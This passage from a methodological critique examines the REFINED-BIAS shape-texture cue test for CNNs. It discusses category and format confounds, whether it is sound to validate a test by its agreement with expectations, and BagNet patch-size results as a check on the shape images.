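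Comparing two networks on the same images removes only part of this problem. Any fixed difference in difficulty affects both networks, but a new training method could make one of them better at recognising man-made objects in general. If most of the shape categories are man-made and most of the texture categories are not, that network's measured shape preference will rise even if it uses shape no more than before.

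The format also differs. Texture images contain pieces of real photographs, whereas shape images are line drawings, which CNNs trained on photographs have always classified poorly. A network that handles unusual images better will therefore gain more on shape images. Most of the mixed-image recipes include RandAugment, a set of random alterations. One of these, solarisation, inverts the bright parts of a photograph and may make white lines on black more familiar. This could partly explain the large rise in shape sensitivity for these networks, from 0.56 to 0.83 in the table.

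A partial remedy would be to use only categories with both a distinctive shape and a distinctive surface, such as pineapples, and make both kinds of image for each. Any difference between the results for the two cues could then not come from a difference in categories. This would leave fewer categories to choose from and would not solve the problem of format.

Kim and colleagues defend their selection with a test on categories where neither cue is distinctive. In this test, none of the four kinds of training that should favour shape made a significant difference, but adversarial training, which should not favour shape, did. The researchers take this as proof that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. That is plausible, since nobody can measure sensitivity to a cue that is barely present. But it also means that the main results depend on the choice of categories, and that the pattern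 reverses with other categories.

### Is agreement with expectation enough?

The main argument for REFINED-BIAS is that its results match what Kim and colleagues expected. They grouped the networks by type of training and predicted that training with mixed images, with distorted textures, directly for shape, or without labels would raise shape preference, while adversarial training would leave it unchanged. On the new images, all four predicted increases were statistically significant and adversarial training made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Results on the original set matched only the prediction for distorted textures. All eight networks trained on mixed images, for example, scored slightly lower on that set than the ordinary ResNet-50.

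A good test should detect effects that are already well established. Training on stylised photographs is a reasonable example, because it makes texture useless as a cue. The prediction for adversarial training is much weaker, because a training method can have effects beyond its aim. If adversarial training also makes a network depend less on fine texture, the effect measured with the original set was real.

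If researchers judge a test by whether its results match their expectations, they will also find it hard to learn anything unexpected from it. In 2018, most researchers would have predicted that CNNs recognise objects by shape. By this standard, they should have rejected the original cue-conflict set because of its most important result, that the CNNs relied more on texture.

Kim and colleagues apply the same standard to Burgert's method. They report that it shows either a texture preference or no change in networks trained to favour shape, and they count this as a failure. But a measure of reliance need not agree with a measure of how well a network recognises isolated cues. A network that gets better at using shape may also handle shuffled images better, and would then appear to rely on shape less.

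The BagNets provide a better check, because their design limits what they can see. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels can't use an object's outline, whatever its training. If the shape images measure shape over larger distances, BagNets should do badly on them and improve as their patches grow, while doing well on the texture images throughout:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
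|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The results follow this pattern. BagNet-33's shape sensitivity is more than double BagNet-17's, but its texture sensitivity is no higher. BagNet-33 is also more accurate on ordinary photographs, but general ability can't easily explain a gain in shape sensitivity alone. The white lines may still be an unfamiliar format for all four networks. Even so, this comparison supports the new images more strongly than the predictions about training do, because it depends on the information available to the networks rather than on what researchers expect them to have learned.
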